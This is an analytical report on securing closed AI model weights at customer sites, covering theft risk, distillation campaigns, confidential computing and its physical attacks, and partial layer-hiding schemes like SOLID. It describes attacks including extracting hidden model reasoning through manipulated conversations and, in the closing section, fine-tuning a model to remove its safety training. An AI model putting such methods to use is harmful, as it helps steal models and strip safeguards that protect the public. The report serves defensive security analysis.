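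A year earlier, Meta had lost control of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, in a similar way. It had offered the weights to approved researchers, and copies were soon circulating online. Both companies had given recipients copies they could run and pass on. Mensch said Mistral had distributed its model "quite openly", so the Mistral case is weak evidence about a locked system like an AI Factory, but much better evidence about an ordinary licence to self-host.

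When the model stays with the vendor, thieves can still steal a customer's access to it. In the criminal campaigns that Anthropic described in September 2026, attackers stole victims' *API keys*, the codes that let a company's software use a hosted AI model, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A vendor can end this access by cancelling the key, but it has no equivalent remedy for stolen weights.

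The public record probably understates how often thieves succeed. A bank and its vendor would both have reasons not to disclose a theft. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND also said the vast majority of the most serious state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

RAND also counts distillation among its 38 attacks, but distillation takes more work than copying the weights and yields less. The attacker has to collect a great many of the model's answers and pay to train another model on them, and the resulting imitation is probably best at whatever the questions covered.

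In 2026, vendors disclosed very large-scale distillation of their hosted models. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. During its campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of the model's release.

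By September the numbers were much larger. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a single Alibaba operation involved 151 million exchanges. The same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory that named six companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy.

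OpenAI was also a target. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, the record a model makes while working through a task. OpenAI withholds this record from users. The operators manipulated their conversations with the models rather than breaking into a database. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI connected part of the campaign to Moonshot, though without hard evidence.

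Anthropic found the campaigns reported in February by comparing accounts. A single request to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts look suspicious. Some of the accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their requests. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that distillers were obtaining around 90 to 99 percent less data because of newer methods. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the drop to safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning.

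In an AI Factory, Anthropic cannot make these comparisons because it does not see the requests. The size of the installation would not be much of an obstacle either. At an illustrative rate of ten requests a second, a site could produce 16 million answers in under three weeks and 151 million in about six months. Safeguards that limit how much of its reasoning the model reveals could still work there if AWS included them in the software, because they do not require monitoring many accounts.

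A Chinese developer would find it hard to order an AI Factory under a false name, because AWS has to inspect the site and spend months installing the equipment. The developer could more easily bribe someone at a genuine customer, break into the customer's network, or buy access from an organisation that shares the site. The NSA, CISA and FBI say distillers already buy access to hosted models through intermediaries that hide the buyer's identity.

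AWS might notice an unexplained rise in requests, if it collects such figures and passes them on. The customer could see more in its own logs, but it would need a reason to look. Distillation uses computing that the customer has paid for, but the vendor bears the main loss. On-site deployment therefore removes the vendor's best way of detecting distillation, but it also makes it harder for a distiller to get an account.

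### How the risk grows with the number of sites

A thief needs only one copy of a model, so a vendor that installs it at many sites needs all of them to stay secure. Suppose that each site has the same chance, *p*, of having the weights stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of the *n* sites has a theft that year is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

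| Yearly chance of theft at each site | 1 site | 20 sites | 100 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 33.2% | 86.7% |

The values of *p* are illustrative, because nobody has published enough data to estimate the real one. The table shows that a risk that seems negligible to each customer can be serious for the vendor. A bank with a 0.5% annual chance of theft should expect one theft about every 200 years, but a vendor with 100 such customers should expect one about every two years.

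The risk also grows with time. If *p* stays the same, 20 sites over five years carry the same 39% risk as 100 sites over one year. A later theft would probably do less damage, however, because weights lose much of their value when better models appear. Mensch could joke about the Mistral leak partly because the model was already old.

The assumption that sites are independent is doubtful for AI Factories, because AWS builds them from similar hardware and software. If the whole 0.5% risk at each site comes from a flaw that would open every site at once, the chance of at least one theft is 0.5% whether there is one site or 100. If half the risk comes from the shared flaw and half from local causes, the chance for 100 sites is about 22%. For a given risk at each site, shared flaws therefore make at least one theft less likely than the simple formula suggests.

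The chance that attackers find a flaw shared by every site probably rises with the number of sites, because a flaw that gives access to 100 sites is worth much more effort to find than one that gives access to a single site. RAND cites research in which attackers who found an unknown software flaw typically had five years before anyone else detected it. If a shared flaw adds a yearly chance *q* of theft to a local risk *p* at each of *n* sites, the total yearly chance is 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *q* held at 5% and *p* at 0.5%, the total is 5.5% for one site, 14% for 20 and 42% for 100. The vendor would take on most of the shared risk with its first customer. It might face that risk even without customer sites, if the same flaw exists in the cloud data centres that already hold its weights.

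Uniform systems are easier to fix, though. AWS can send a fix to all its AI Factories, while a vendor that licenses its model to 100 different IT departments must rely on each one to install it. According to RAND, criminals broke into systems between 2015 and 2018 through flaws identified as early as 2010, because the owners had not updated their software.

Some sites are also guarded less well than others, and a thief can choose the weakest. If a vendor's model runs at 20 sites, each with a 0.5% risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 9.5%. If one of those sites has a 5% risk instead, the chance rises to 13.6%. Turning away that customer would lower it to about 9%. To get the same reduction while keeping that customer, the vendor would have to drop about ten of the other 19.

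## Encrypting the model while it runs, and the limits of hardware protection

A vendor that wants to accept some less careful customers can try to make the weights unreadable on site, even to the people who run the machines. Ordinary encryption does not protect the weights once a machine has decrypted them to run the model. Computing directly on encrypted data avoids decryption but is too slow for large models. It can be up to 10,000 times slower, according to Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues' *Fortify Your Foundations* (2024).

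*Confidential computing* is the practical substitute. The processor isolates an area of memory, called a *trusted execution environment* or *enclave*, that even the machine's operating system cannot read. Software decrypts the weights only inside that area. An administrator who logs in to the rest of the machine can start, stop or disconnect it, but cannot find a usable copy of the model.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

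Suppose a vendor licenses a model to a bank that runs its own servers. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of a design for putting closed models on customers' premises, sets out roughly this sequence:

1. The vendor encrypts the weights and builds the software that will run them. It also writes a policy stating which software and hardware may receive the key.
2. The bank sets up the servers and starts the vendor's software inside an enclave.
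3. A checking service, called the verifier, sends the enclave a fresh random number. The hardware returns an *attestation*, a signed report of the software and settings it is running, tied to that number so that nobody can reuse an old report.
4. The verifier compares the report with the values the vendor approved. It rejects unfamiliar software, for example, or a graphics chip with its security features turned off.
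5. If the report passes, a key service sends the key to the enclave over an encrypted connection.
6. The vendor's software decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins to answer the bank's requests.

Without the attestation, the bank could write a program that imitates an enclave and requests the key. The signature is hard to fake because it depends on a secret that the manufacturer builds into each chip. The vendor therefore no longer has to trust the bank's administrators, but it must trust the chip makers and whoever runs the key service.

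### Who holds the key

The vendor creates the key and sets the conditions for releasing it, but the service that applies those conditions may be in the customer's building, as it is in Nvidia's design, where the vendor loads its keys into a service on the premises. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the dangers the design does not cover. If that administrator works for the bank, a thief might do better to bribe them than to bribe anyone who looks after the model's servers. Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* uses software from the security company Fortanix to release the key, but buying the software does not settle who administers it. The vendor is safest running the key service itself, away from the customer's premises.

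If the vendor stops issuing the key, a model that is already running will usually keep running. Attestation typically happens once, at start-up, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, so the enclave already has the key. The model fails at the next restart, when the key service refuses to issue the key again. A customer could put off restarting for months, although it would probably have to skip security updates.

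A vendor can shorten this period by writing software that stops unless it obtains a fresh key every day or week. This works well over a network. At an air-gapped site, the vendor cannot remotely stop the key service from issuing keys, so it has to load keys that expire and send someone with new ones.

### Protecting the data and protecting the weights

The same hardware can protect the customer's data from the operator and the vendor's weights from the customer. A system can do either without the other, and *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, treats them as independent aims that need separate designs.

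Intel's and AMD's protected processors can protect either a customer's data or a vendor's model weights. Intel's SGX isolates part of an application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a *virtual machine*, a computer simulated in software that shares physical hardware with others. Each keeps whoever administers the physical machine out of the isolated area, called an enclave. If a hospital runs its own software and an open-weight model in an enclave at a cloud company, the processor protects the hospital's data from that company. The same processor protects a vendor's weights from the hospital when the vendor runs its software in an enclave there and controls the key.

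Large models do most of their arithmetic on accelerators, so protecting only the main processor would leave the weights exposed. Nvidia has built confidential computing into its graphics chips since the H100, and it and Google announced that on-site Gemini would use the feature. According to Nvidia, a hosted service protects the vendor's model and open weights on the customer's machines protect the customer's data, while confidential computing protects both. The vendor supposedly "retains exclusive control" of the weights in the customer's building.

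The customer, however, has to accept software it cannot inspect. Nvidia's threat model excludes malicious software supplied by the vendor and programs that record the requests they handle. A bank can restrict the enclave's network connections, but Nvidia suggests that high-security customers may still want a source code review or an outside audit. The chip itself is also hard to check independently. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of Nvidia's system, found that the system encrypts bulk data but not always the information around it, and that its proprietary parts hinder analysis.

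AWS's equivalent is the Nitro System, which moves storage, networking and isolation onto separate hardware that AWS designs. *Zero Operator Access* means that AWS's staff have no technical means of logging in to these machines or reading what they process. AWS's post *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes how this works in Mantle, the software that runs models for Bedrock. Mantle has no remote-login tools and accepts only signed updates. As the post defines it, the promise covers customer data, such as prompts and answers.

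Amazon emphasised the same promise when it announced on-site Claude. It says Nitro v7 provides Zero Operator Access for both Trainium and Nvidia chips, and then discusses who can see customers' content. Amazon directly answers a bank's worry that AWS might read its files, but addresses Anthropic's worry about the bank only by saying that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements.

Claude's weights probably have some protection from the bank. In Mantle, the services that handle weights also use attestation, and Bedrock runs models in an account AWS owns. If AI Factories work the same way, the bank's staff can send Claude a request but have no login on the machines that hold the weights. Closing those machines to AWS's staff also helps Anthropic, because a hacker who steals an AWS employee's password gains less.

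The gap is wider for a customer that rents plain machines from AWS and runs a licensed model on them itself. Zero Operator Access then keeps out AWS but not the customer's own administrators. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* explains how to build a machine that keeps them out too. Until September 2025, customers could not verify that a machine was configured this way, as AWS (2025) acknowledged when it introduced attestation for its rented machines. A customer can now prove the configuration to outsiders, including a vendor deciding whether to release a key.

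| | Does it protect the customer's data from the operator? | Does it protect the vendor's weights from the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD processors | Yes, if the customer can trust the software in the enclave | Yes, if the vendor controls that software and the key |
| Nvidia's confidential graphics chips, with a protected processor | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
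| Nitro machines that the customer administers | Yes, this is AWS's main promise | Only with extra configuration and attestation |
| Bedrock in an AI Factory | Yes, according to AWS | Probably, because AWS administers the machines |

These answers apply to people who attack through software or a network, not to someone who opens the machine.

The evidence for Nitro's security goes beyond AWS's own claims, but it has gaps. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, lists a 2023 review in which the security firm NCC Group affirmed AWS's claims, and describes a 330,000-line, computer-checked proof that virtual machines on Nitro cannot leak information to one another. But the review is older than Nitro v7 and AI Factories, and the proof concerns software. At the launch of v7, AWS's chief executive gave detailed figures for speed but spoke about security only in general terms, according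 to Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*.

### What full protection costs

Huang and colleagues rejected full protection partly because it would slow the model down, and proposed hiding only some of its layers. Older research supported them, with some studies reporting hundredfold slowdowns. But in 2024, Chrapek and colleagues ran two versions of Llama 2 entirely inside Intel's enclaves and lost less than 10% of normal performance. Those models were small, with 7 and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and ran without graphics chips.

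Nvidia has since tested Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, on its B300 chips with an Intel TDX processor. It compared how many *tokens* (words or pieces of words) each chip produced per second with protection on and off, for short and long prompts and 4 to 256 simultaneous requests.

| Length of prompt | Loss of output with protection on |
|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 2.0% to 7.5% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1.0% to 3.6% |

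The average loss across the 14 settings is just under 4%, so Nvidia's advertised "up to" 98% of normal performance describes the better cases. Nvidia also has an interest in making the loss look small, because it sells the chips. Even so, the worst result is far smaller than a hundredfold slowdown. A plausible explanation is that protection mainly slows how work and data are sent to the graphics chip, which matters less when each batch of work is large.

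Nvidia doesn't give the cost in dollars, but the loss of speed allows a rough estimate. In Nvidia's worst case, a customer loses 7.5% of its output and needs about 8.1% more hardware to do the same work. If its servers cost $10 million, for example, the extra hardware would cost about $810,000, compared with $400,000 on average and $100,000 in the best case.

The customer also needs staff who understand the system. VentureBeat cites a survey in which 84% of respondents had difficulty validating attestations and 75% reported a skills gap. An organisation with older chips would have to replace them, and the largest models may need the newest racks. Nvidia's Blackwell generation can extend protection across up to eight linked chips. The server in Nvidia's reference design has about 760 gibibytes of graphics memory, too little for a one-terabyte model unless the vendor compresses it. The later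 Rubin generation extends protection to a whole rack, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

For a vendor whose customers are buying new hardware anyway, speed is no longer a good reason to leave most of a model unprotected.

### When the customer can open the machine

Cloud companies were the main market for confidential computing as it developed. A customer renting a protected machine in the cloud worries about a dishonest administrator or another tenant. The cloud company guards the building and would lose a great deal of business if it were caught tampering with servers. On-site deployment gives physical access to the customer, the party from whom the vendor wants to protect the weights.

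In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on these processors within a few weeks.

| Attack | What the researchers exposed | Equipment cost | Manufacturers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Data inside Intel SGX enclaves; it also undermined attestation on AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 | Intel and AMD: outside what the products protect against |
| WireTap | The secret key that Intel SGX uses to sign attestations | About $1,000 or less | Intel: outside what the product protects against |
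| TEE.fail | Secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including attestation keys | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD: the same, with no fix planned |

Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with an older type of memory, so a vendor could have avoided them by requiring new machines. That requirement would not stop TEE.fail, which The Hacker News (2025) reported was the first such attack on the current type, DDR5. It succeeded on fully updated machines that still had trusted status. The equipment, some of it second-hand, cost under $1,000, according to CyberInsider. That price would not deter anyone trying to steal a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

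The attestation keys matter most to a vendor. Someone who has one can sign a false report, and a key service that accepts the report will send the model's key to a machine with no protection. The researchers showed that this also defeats Nvidia's protection, since Nvidia's system relies partly on a report from the main processor. They did not steal a commercial model. However, a 2024 study called HyperTheft had already extracted model weights from a protected environment, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk.

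TEE.fail requires control of the server's operating system as well as physical access, though the attack then takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A bank that runs a licensed model has both kinds of access. In an AI Factory, AWS controls the operating system, so a thief among the bank's staff would need an accomplice at AWS or a way to break in remotely. This advantage of vendor-operated deployment comes from dividing control between two companies, not from the chips.

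The three teams attacked Intel's and AMD's protections, so their results do not show whether Nitro would resist a similar attack. AWS uses processors from both manufacturers, which is a reason for caution. Wilson says the Nitro Security Chip protects against physical attacks, but does not say which ones or how AWS tested it.

SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. Their position is defensible, because they never promised to protect a machine from someone who can take it apart. Nvidia's threat model also excludes physical attack, which is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that a vendor keeps exclusive control of weights on a customer's premises. Cohere is more candid. Its *Security Model*, which covers a service that protects customers' data in enclaves, lists attacks that need deep physical access as a remaining risk.

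Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that RAND wants the enclave to protect against physical attacks when a model is dangerous enough to need RAND's SL4 or SL5. A processor cannot meet that condition on its own if its manufacturer excludes physical attacks from the threats it is designed to resist.

Confidential computing is still worth having, because most thieves will not be able to carry out a physical attack. A storage administrator who copies the model's files, or anyone who finds a backup or a discarded disk, gets only encrypted data. Confidential computing would probably have prevented the Mistral leak if the employee had only ordinary access to the files. In the earlier illustration of 100 independent sites, cutting each site's yearly chance of theft from 0.5% to 0.1% would lower the vendor's yearly chance of at least one theft from 39% to under 10%.

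### What a vendor can add

The cheapest addition is a stricter rule for releasing keys. A vendor can record the identity of every chip when its staff install the servers, and refuse attestations from any other machine. Otherwise, a thief might use an attestation key taken from a second-hand server, without needing access to the bank's machines. The rule does not protect against an attack on a listed server, but the vendor can at least remove a suspect machine from the list.

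Tamper detection makes the listed servers harder to attack. Banks already protect card PINs with small devices called hardware security modules, and the better ones erase their keys when someone opens the case. A vendor could ask for a rack with sensors on its doors and covers that cut the power when triggered. The key service would then block the model from restarting until someone had inspected the machine. This is harder to do for a rack than for a sealed box, because technicians regularly open racks to replace parts. Every false alarm would also shut down the bank's model, so the bank would have reason to object to sensitive settings.

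A locked cage with cameras costs little compared with the servers and keeps out cleaners, electricians and other tenants of a shared data centre. It offers much less protection against the customer's own management, which can order someone to cut the lock.

The vendor or its partner can also station its own staff beside the machines. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about five employees, since a week has 168 hours and people take holidays. At an illustrative $150,000 per employee, staffing a site would cost $750,000 a year. Nvidia's worst-case slowdown would add slightly more than that to the price of $10 million of servers, but only once. Posting two people together, so that a thief has to bribe both, would double the staffing cost. AWS is better placed than most vendors to pay for this, because it already sends technicians to its AI Factories.

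Inspection is cheaper, but an attack that takes three minutes can easily happen between visits. Seals and component checks may then show that someone opened a server. The servers in Nvidia's reference design include a check that compares their parts with those that left the factory. Seals give a customer that wants to keep its contract a reason not to open a server, but they matter very little to a thief who expects to be gone before the next inspection. Finding a broken seal also does not help the vendor get the weights back.

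## Hiding a few layers so that customers can fine-tune the rest

A bank that runs a fully encrypted model can send it questions, but the bank's engineers cannot fine-tune it with their own tools because they cannot access the weights. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the final version of their paper on vendors' risks, proposes a compromise called SOLID. The vendor locks a few layers of the model in secure hardware on the customer's site and leaves the others open. The customer can retrain most of the model on private data, but anyone who copies the open layers gets an incomplete model.

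### What a thief would have to rebuild

A language model is a stack of *layers*. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, changes them and passes the result to the next layer. Llama2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, has 80 layers.

SOLID hides the model's earliest layers in a secure enclave. These layers process each request first, and ordinary graphics chips run the rest. Fine-tuning adjusts weights by working backwards from the model's answer, so the customer can stop before reaching the enclave and leave the hidden layers unchanged.

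Huang and colleagues assume that the thief has all the open weights, knows the design of the hidden layers, and can record both the model's answers and the numbers that leave the enclave. The thief replaces the hidden layers with randomly initialized ones and trains them. In the FT-all attack, the thief trains the whole patched model to reproduce the original's answers. In FT-closed, the thief uses the same answers but trains only the replacement layers. In SEM, the thief trains the replacement layers to reproduce the numbers that leave the enclave, not the model's answers.

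The *distillation ratio* measures how well hiding layers protects a model from being copied. It is the copy's score on a test divided by the original's score, so a lower ratio means better protection. If the original gets 80% of the questions right and the copy gets 20%, the ratio is 25%.

### How SOLID picks the number of layers

The vendor wants to hide as few layers as possible while keeping the ratio close to what it would be with every layer hidden. Finding that number by direct testing would mean running the attack once for each number of layers the vendor could hide, up to 80 times for Llama2-70B.

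As a shortcut, SOLID replaces the first layer with a random one and measures the model's *loss*, which is higher when the model predicts text less accurately. It then does the same with the first two layers, the first three, and so on, until the loss is nearly as high as it would be if every layer were random. This takes 1,500 sample texts and no training.

In Llama2-7B, a smaller model with 32 layers, the loss is 11.11 when only the first layer is randomized and 11.19 when all of them are. With a tolerance of 5%, the loss has to reach 10.63, so hiding the first layer is enough. Randomizing a single layer near the end gives a loss of only 3.06, which leaves a thief much less to repair.

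The shortcut assumes that training on a fairly small dataset barely changes the weights of a very large network, so the loss at the start of an attack predicts the loss at the end. In four of the models tested, the starting loss was strongly correlated with the average distillation ratio (−0.92 to −0.98). The shortcut failed in OPT-350M, a much smaller model, where hiding the middle layers worked best.

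However, the term that this argument neglects grows in proportion to the number of training examples. The shortcut therefore predicts a model's resistance less accurately for large attacks, which should worry a vendor more than small ones.

### The theorem about early layers

Huang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for hiding early layers. Their theorem concerns an idealised model with infinitely many layers, each containing only *attention*, the operation that mixes information between tokens. The vendor hides one layer, a fraction α of the way up the model.

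In this model, each layer doubles the part of the signal that all tokens share but multiplies the differences between tokens by at most 1 + β, so the differences shrink relative to the shared part. Here β is between 0 and 1 and depends on how large the weights can be. The critical depth in the proof is α* = log₂(2 / (1 + β)). If β is 0.5, α* is about 0.415.

If the hidden layer is below that depth and the thief replaces it using a randomised process such as ordinary training, the copy's output almost surely collapses, meaning that every token ends up with the same numbers and the output no longer distinguishes one word from another. If the hidden layer is above that depth, the theorem proves only that copies of some models avoid this collapse.

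The theorem supports SOLID less than it seems to. The original model's weights also came from randomised training, so by the same argument the original should apparently collapse too, unless its weights are among the rare exceptions. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a copy should fail while the original works. Real models also have a limited number of layers, which contain more than attention.

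The experiments are better evidence that position matters. When Huang and colleagues hid one layer of Llama2-7B at a time, the copy was poor if the hidden layer came before about the fourteenth, and better if it came later. In Mistral-7B the change came at about the twenty-fourth layer. In Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, only hiding the first pair of layers gave good protection. A vendor would have to test its own model to find the safe range.

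### What the experiment found

Huang and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, treating each as if it were secret. The thief had 51,000 training examples, half of them exam questions and half instructions. The researchers then evaluated the copies on 16 standard tests of reasoning, reading, knowledge, coding, mathematics and general ability.

They compared SOLID with three other designs. The first hides every layer. DarkneTZ, an older method for small models, hides only the last layer. SAP-DP leaves the first six layers open, hides the rest and adds noise to the model's output. The table gives the average distillation ratio under FT-all for four of the models.

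| Design | Llama2-70B | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLID | 21.9% | 25.3% | 22.5% | 23.9% |
| SAP-DP | 21.8% | 24.4% | 22.4% | 22.3% |
| Every layer hidden | 22.8% | 25.9% | 22.8% | 22.4% |
| Only the last layer hidden (DarkneTZ) | 77.9% | 86.5% | 73.7% | 88.9% |

The other two attacks did slightly better against SOLID on Llama2-70B, with ratios of 22.6% and 22.4%, but no better than FT-all did with every layer hidden. The clearest comparison is between hiding the first two layers of Llama2-70B, which gave a ratio of about 22%, and hiding the last two, which gave about 75%.

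The final text still gives 1.25% in one place as the share of Llama2-70B's parameters that SOLID hid, but its table gives 2.5%. The table must be right, because SOLID hid two of the 80 layers. DarkneTZ hid 1.25%.

The copies made from SOLID, with a ratio of 21.9%, were no better than guessing. Many of the tests are multiple choice, so a program that guessed at random on those and scored zero on the others would have a ratio of about 23% against Llama2-70B.

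Customers lost little performance by leaving the hidden layers unchanged. After fine-tuning for coding, Llama2-70B scored 44.0 with SOLID's two layers hidden and 44.6 with none hidden, compared with 24.9 without fine-tuning. In law, the corresponding scores were 93.9, 94.2 and 79.6. But hiding extra layers as a safety margin can make fine-tuning much less effective. Llama2-7B scored 20% in mathematics without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised its score to 29% with one layer hidden, but only to 21% with five hidden.

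The design that hides every layer does poorly here because Huang and colleagues allow no fine-tuning in it. A vendor could instead put its own fine-tuning software inside the enclave and let the customer supply the data. For the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models, Huang and colleagues used LoRA or a variant of it, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the originals unchanged. That approach would suit an enclave well. The customer would have less choice of methods and would have to trust the vendor's software with its data, but the vendor would not have to expose 78 of 80 layers. Now that full protection slows a new server by only a few percent, this looks like the better choice for most vendors.

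### Whether a larger attack would succeed

SOLID's main claim is that it protects a model about as well as hiding every layer, but that comparison is a weak test. When every layer is hidden, the thief has to train a 70-billion-parameter model from random weights. The attack used 51,000 examples of at most 512 tokens each, or at most about 26 million tokens, while Meta trained Llama 2 on about two trillion. Nobody would expect the attack to work, and if the thief can only guess under both designs, the ratio can't show which is closer to failing.

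When Huang and colleagues increased the number of examples in their attack on Llama2-7B from 51,000 to 500,000, the ratio rose only from 25.3% to 25.8% for SOLID, but from 86.5% to 96.9% for DarkneTZ. This is evidence that collecting more data does not quickly defeat SOLID.

An attack that collects 500,000 examples is still small by current standards. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 collected 32 times as many exchanges. At ten requests a second, a thief at a customer's site could collect 500,000 examples in about 14 hours.

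The results of the larger runs also appear to come from FT-all, but a patient thief would probably prefer SEM. For each token, the hidden layers of Llama2-70B output 8,192 numbers, which reveal far more about those layers than the next word of an answer does. The thief could also start with something better than random layers, such as copies of the open layers next to the hidden ones. Until someone tries SEM with many millions of examples, a vendor can't know how long a thief would need to recreate the hidden layers.

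The models are also old, with Llama 2 and Mistral-7B dating from 2023. Today's best closed models can work through long problems and act as agents, and these tests don't measure those abilities. A thief might be satisfied with a copy that reproduced only such a model's coding ability, even if its average ratio was poor.

### Disguised weights and the attacks on them

Other researchers disguise layers instead of hiding them. The enclave keeps a secret key and does the light work, while an ordinary graphics chip does the heavy arithmetic on scrambled weights. *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) proposed such a design for models on customers' devices, in which the enclave has to approve each request. Its successor, *CoreGuard* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025), aims to do this with less computing and communication.

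In 2026, researchers broke several of these schemes. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack on a system modelled on TransLinkGuard. The system's enclave adds random noise to the numbers it sends to the graphics chip and later subtracts the effect of that noise. Calculating the effect of new noise takes as much computing as the job the enclave is handing over, so practical designs prepare a few noise patterns in advance and mix them in different proportions. An attacker who records enough traffic can identify the patterns, remove them and recover the secret key. This took about six minutes for one layer of a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the attack also scales to models with 405 billion.

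ArrowCloak, a scheme from 2025, adds a different multiple of one secret pattern to each column of a model's weights, then scrambles the order of the weights. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke the scheme by exploiting the shared pattern. Without querying the protected model, they estimated the pattern from the scrambled weights, removed it and matched the columns to those of the public model from which the secret one had been built. They recovered at least 99.92% of the original order, and their rebuilt text and image classifiers agreed with the originals on 94% to 99.5% of inputs.

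*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) then explained why such schemes keep failing. Each of the seven schemes it examined uses one or more of four operations that take little computation: reordering the columns, rescaling them, altering a few entries and adding a simple pattern. Zhou and colleagues showed that any efficient combination of these operations reduces to one general form, and built an attack on that form. They also proposed a stronger disguise, but tested it only against their own attack, on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and do not claim that it is secure against every attack.

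None of these attacks defeats SOLID directly, because SOLID's hidden layers never leave the enclave in any form. Two of the three also work only on a model fine-tuned from a public one, which Claude is not. However, Saini and colleagues dismiss the older approach of shielding only selected layers as incomplete protection.

Vendors still have reason to be cautious, since attackers broke ArrowCloak, another of these schemes, about a year after its publication. If somebody learns to rebuild SOLID's missing layers, the open layers at every customer's site become usable at once, including any that thieves copied earlier and kept. A year of protection might be enough for a model that will soon be commercially out of date, but not for one that could still help someone build a weapon.

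### Splitting the model between the customer and the vendor

The vendor could also keep the hidden layers in its own data centre, where the customer cannot open the machine. In this arrangement, called *split deployment*, the customer runs some layers on site and sends the intermediate numbers over a network to the vendor, which runs the rest. SAP, the basis of SAP-DP, was designed this way, with the customer running the first six layers.

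*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents split learning mainly as a way for organisations with little hardware to adapt a large model without handing over their data. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also considers model owners who are unwilling to hand over all the weights. Split deployment is also attractive for controlling usage, because the vendor can end the customer's access by refusing to run its part of the model.

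The customer gives up some privacy, though, because intermediate numbers can reveal the text that produced them. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) reports high leakage from the early layers of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, and proposes a defence that cuts successful reconstruction of the text to under 2%. Simple defences may not be enough during fine-tuning. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* finds that information can still leak another way if a defence disturbs only the exchanged numbers.

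The vendor and the customer also both have reason to keep the earliest layers. By SOLID's results, the vendor should keep them, but if it runs them in its own building, the customer has to send it the raw text, which defeats the purpose of having the model on site. If the customer keeps the early layers, it has to keep quite a few before the text becomes hard to recover from the numbers it sends, and a thief could copy every layer it keeps. *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a trade-off among five goals: a useful model, private training data, private requests, a secret model and low communication overhead.

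Split deployment can also be slow, since the model produces one token at a time and each token requires a round trip to the vendor. If a round trip takes 50 milliseconds, the trips alone add 50 seconds to an answer of 1,000 tokens. Air-gapped sites cannot use split deployment because they have no connection to the vendor.

| Design | What a thief on site can copy without breaking the enclave | What leaves the building | How the customer can fine-tune |
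|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in an enclave | Encrypted files | Nothing | With the vendor's software, if the vendor provides it |
| SOLID | Everything except the first few layers | Nothing | With its own tools, on the open layers |
| Disguised weights | Scrambled weights, which attackers have unscrambled in several schemes | Nothing | With difficulty, because it cannot read the weights |
| Split with the vendor | The customer's share of the layers | Intermediate numbers that may reveal text | Jointly with the vendor |

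### Fine-tuning and the model's safety training

Even if SOLID prevented theft completely, a customer could still misuse the model. If a hospital can fine-tune a model to write discharge letters, somebody there can also fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Lermen and colleagues cheaply undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B. Huang and colleagues tested SOLID on the same model, but did not try to remove its safety training with the first two layers hidden. However, fine-tuning worked almost as well with SOLID as on a fully open model in every field they tested, and there is no obvious reason why teaching a model to comply with dangerous requests would be an exception.

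One of those fields was "alignment", a label that could falsely reassure a vendor, because the test behind it, MT-Bench, does not measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. It has GPT-4 grade the quality of the model's conversation. SOLID scored 7.46 and the fully open model 7.42, which suggests that customers can change how the model talks to people about as freely as if no layers were hidden.

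A customer could also weaken the safety training by accident. For example, a bank might fine-tune a model on thousands of examples of promptly helping its staff and none of refusing a request, without thinking to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

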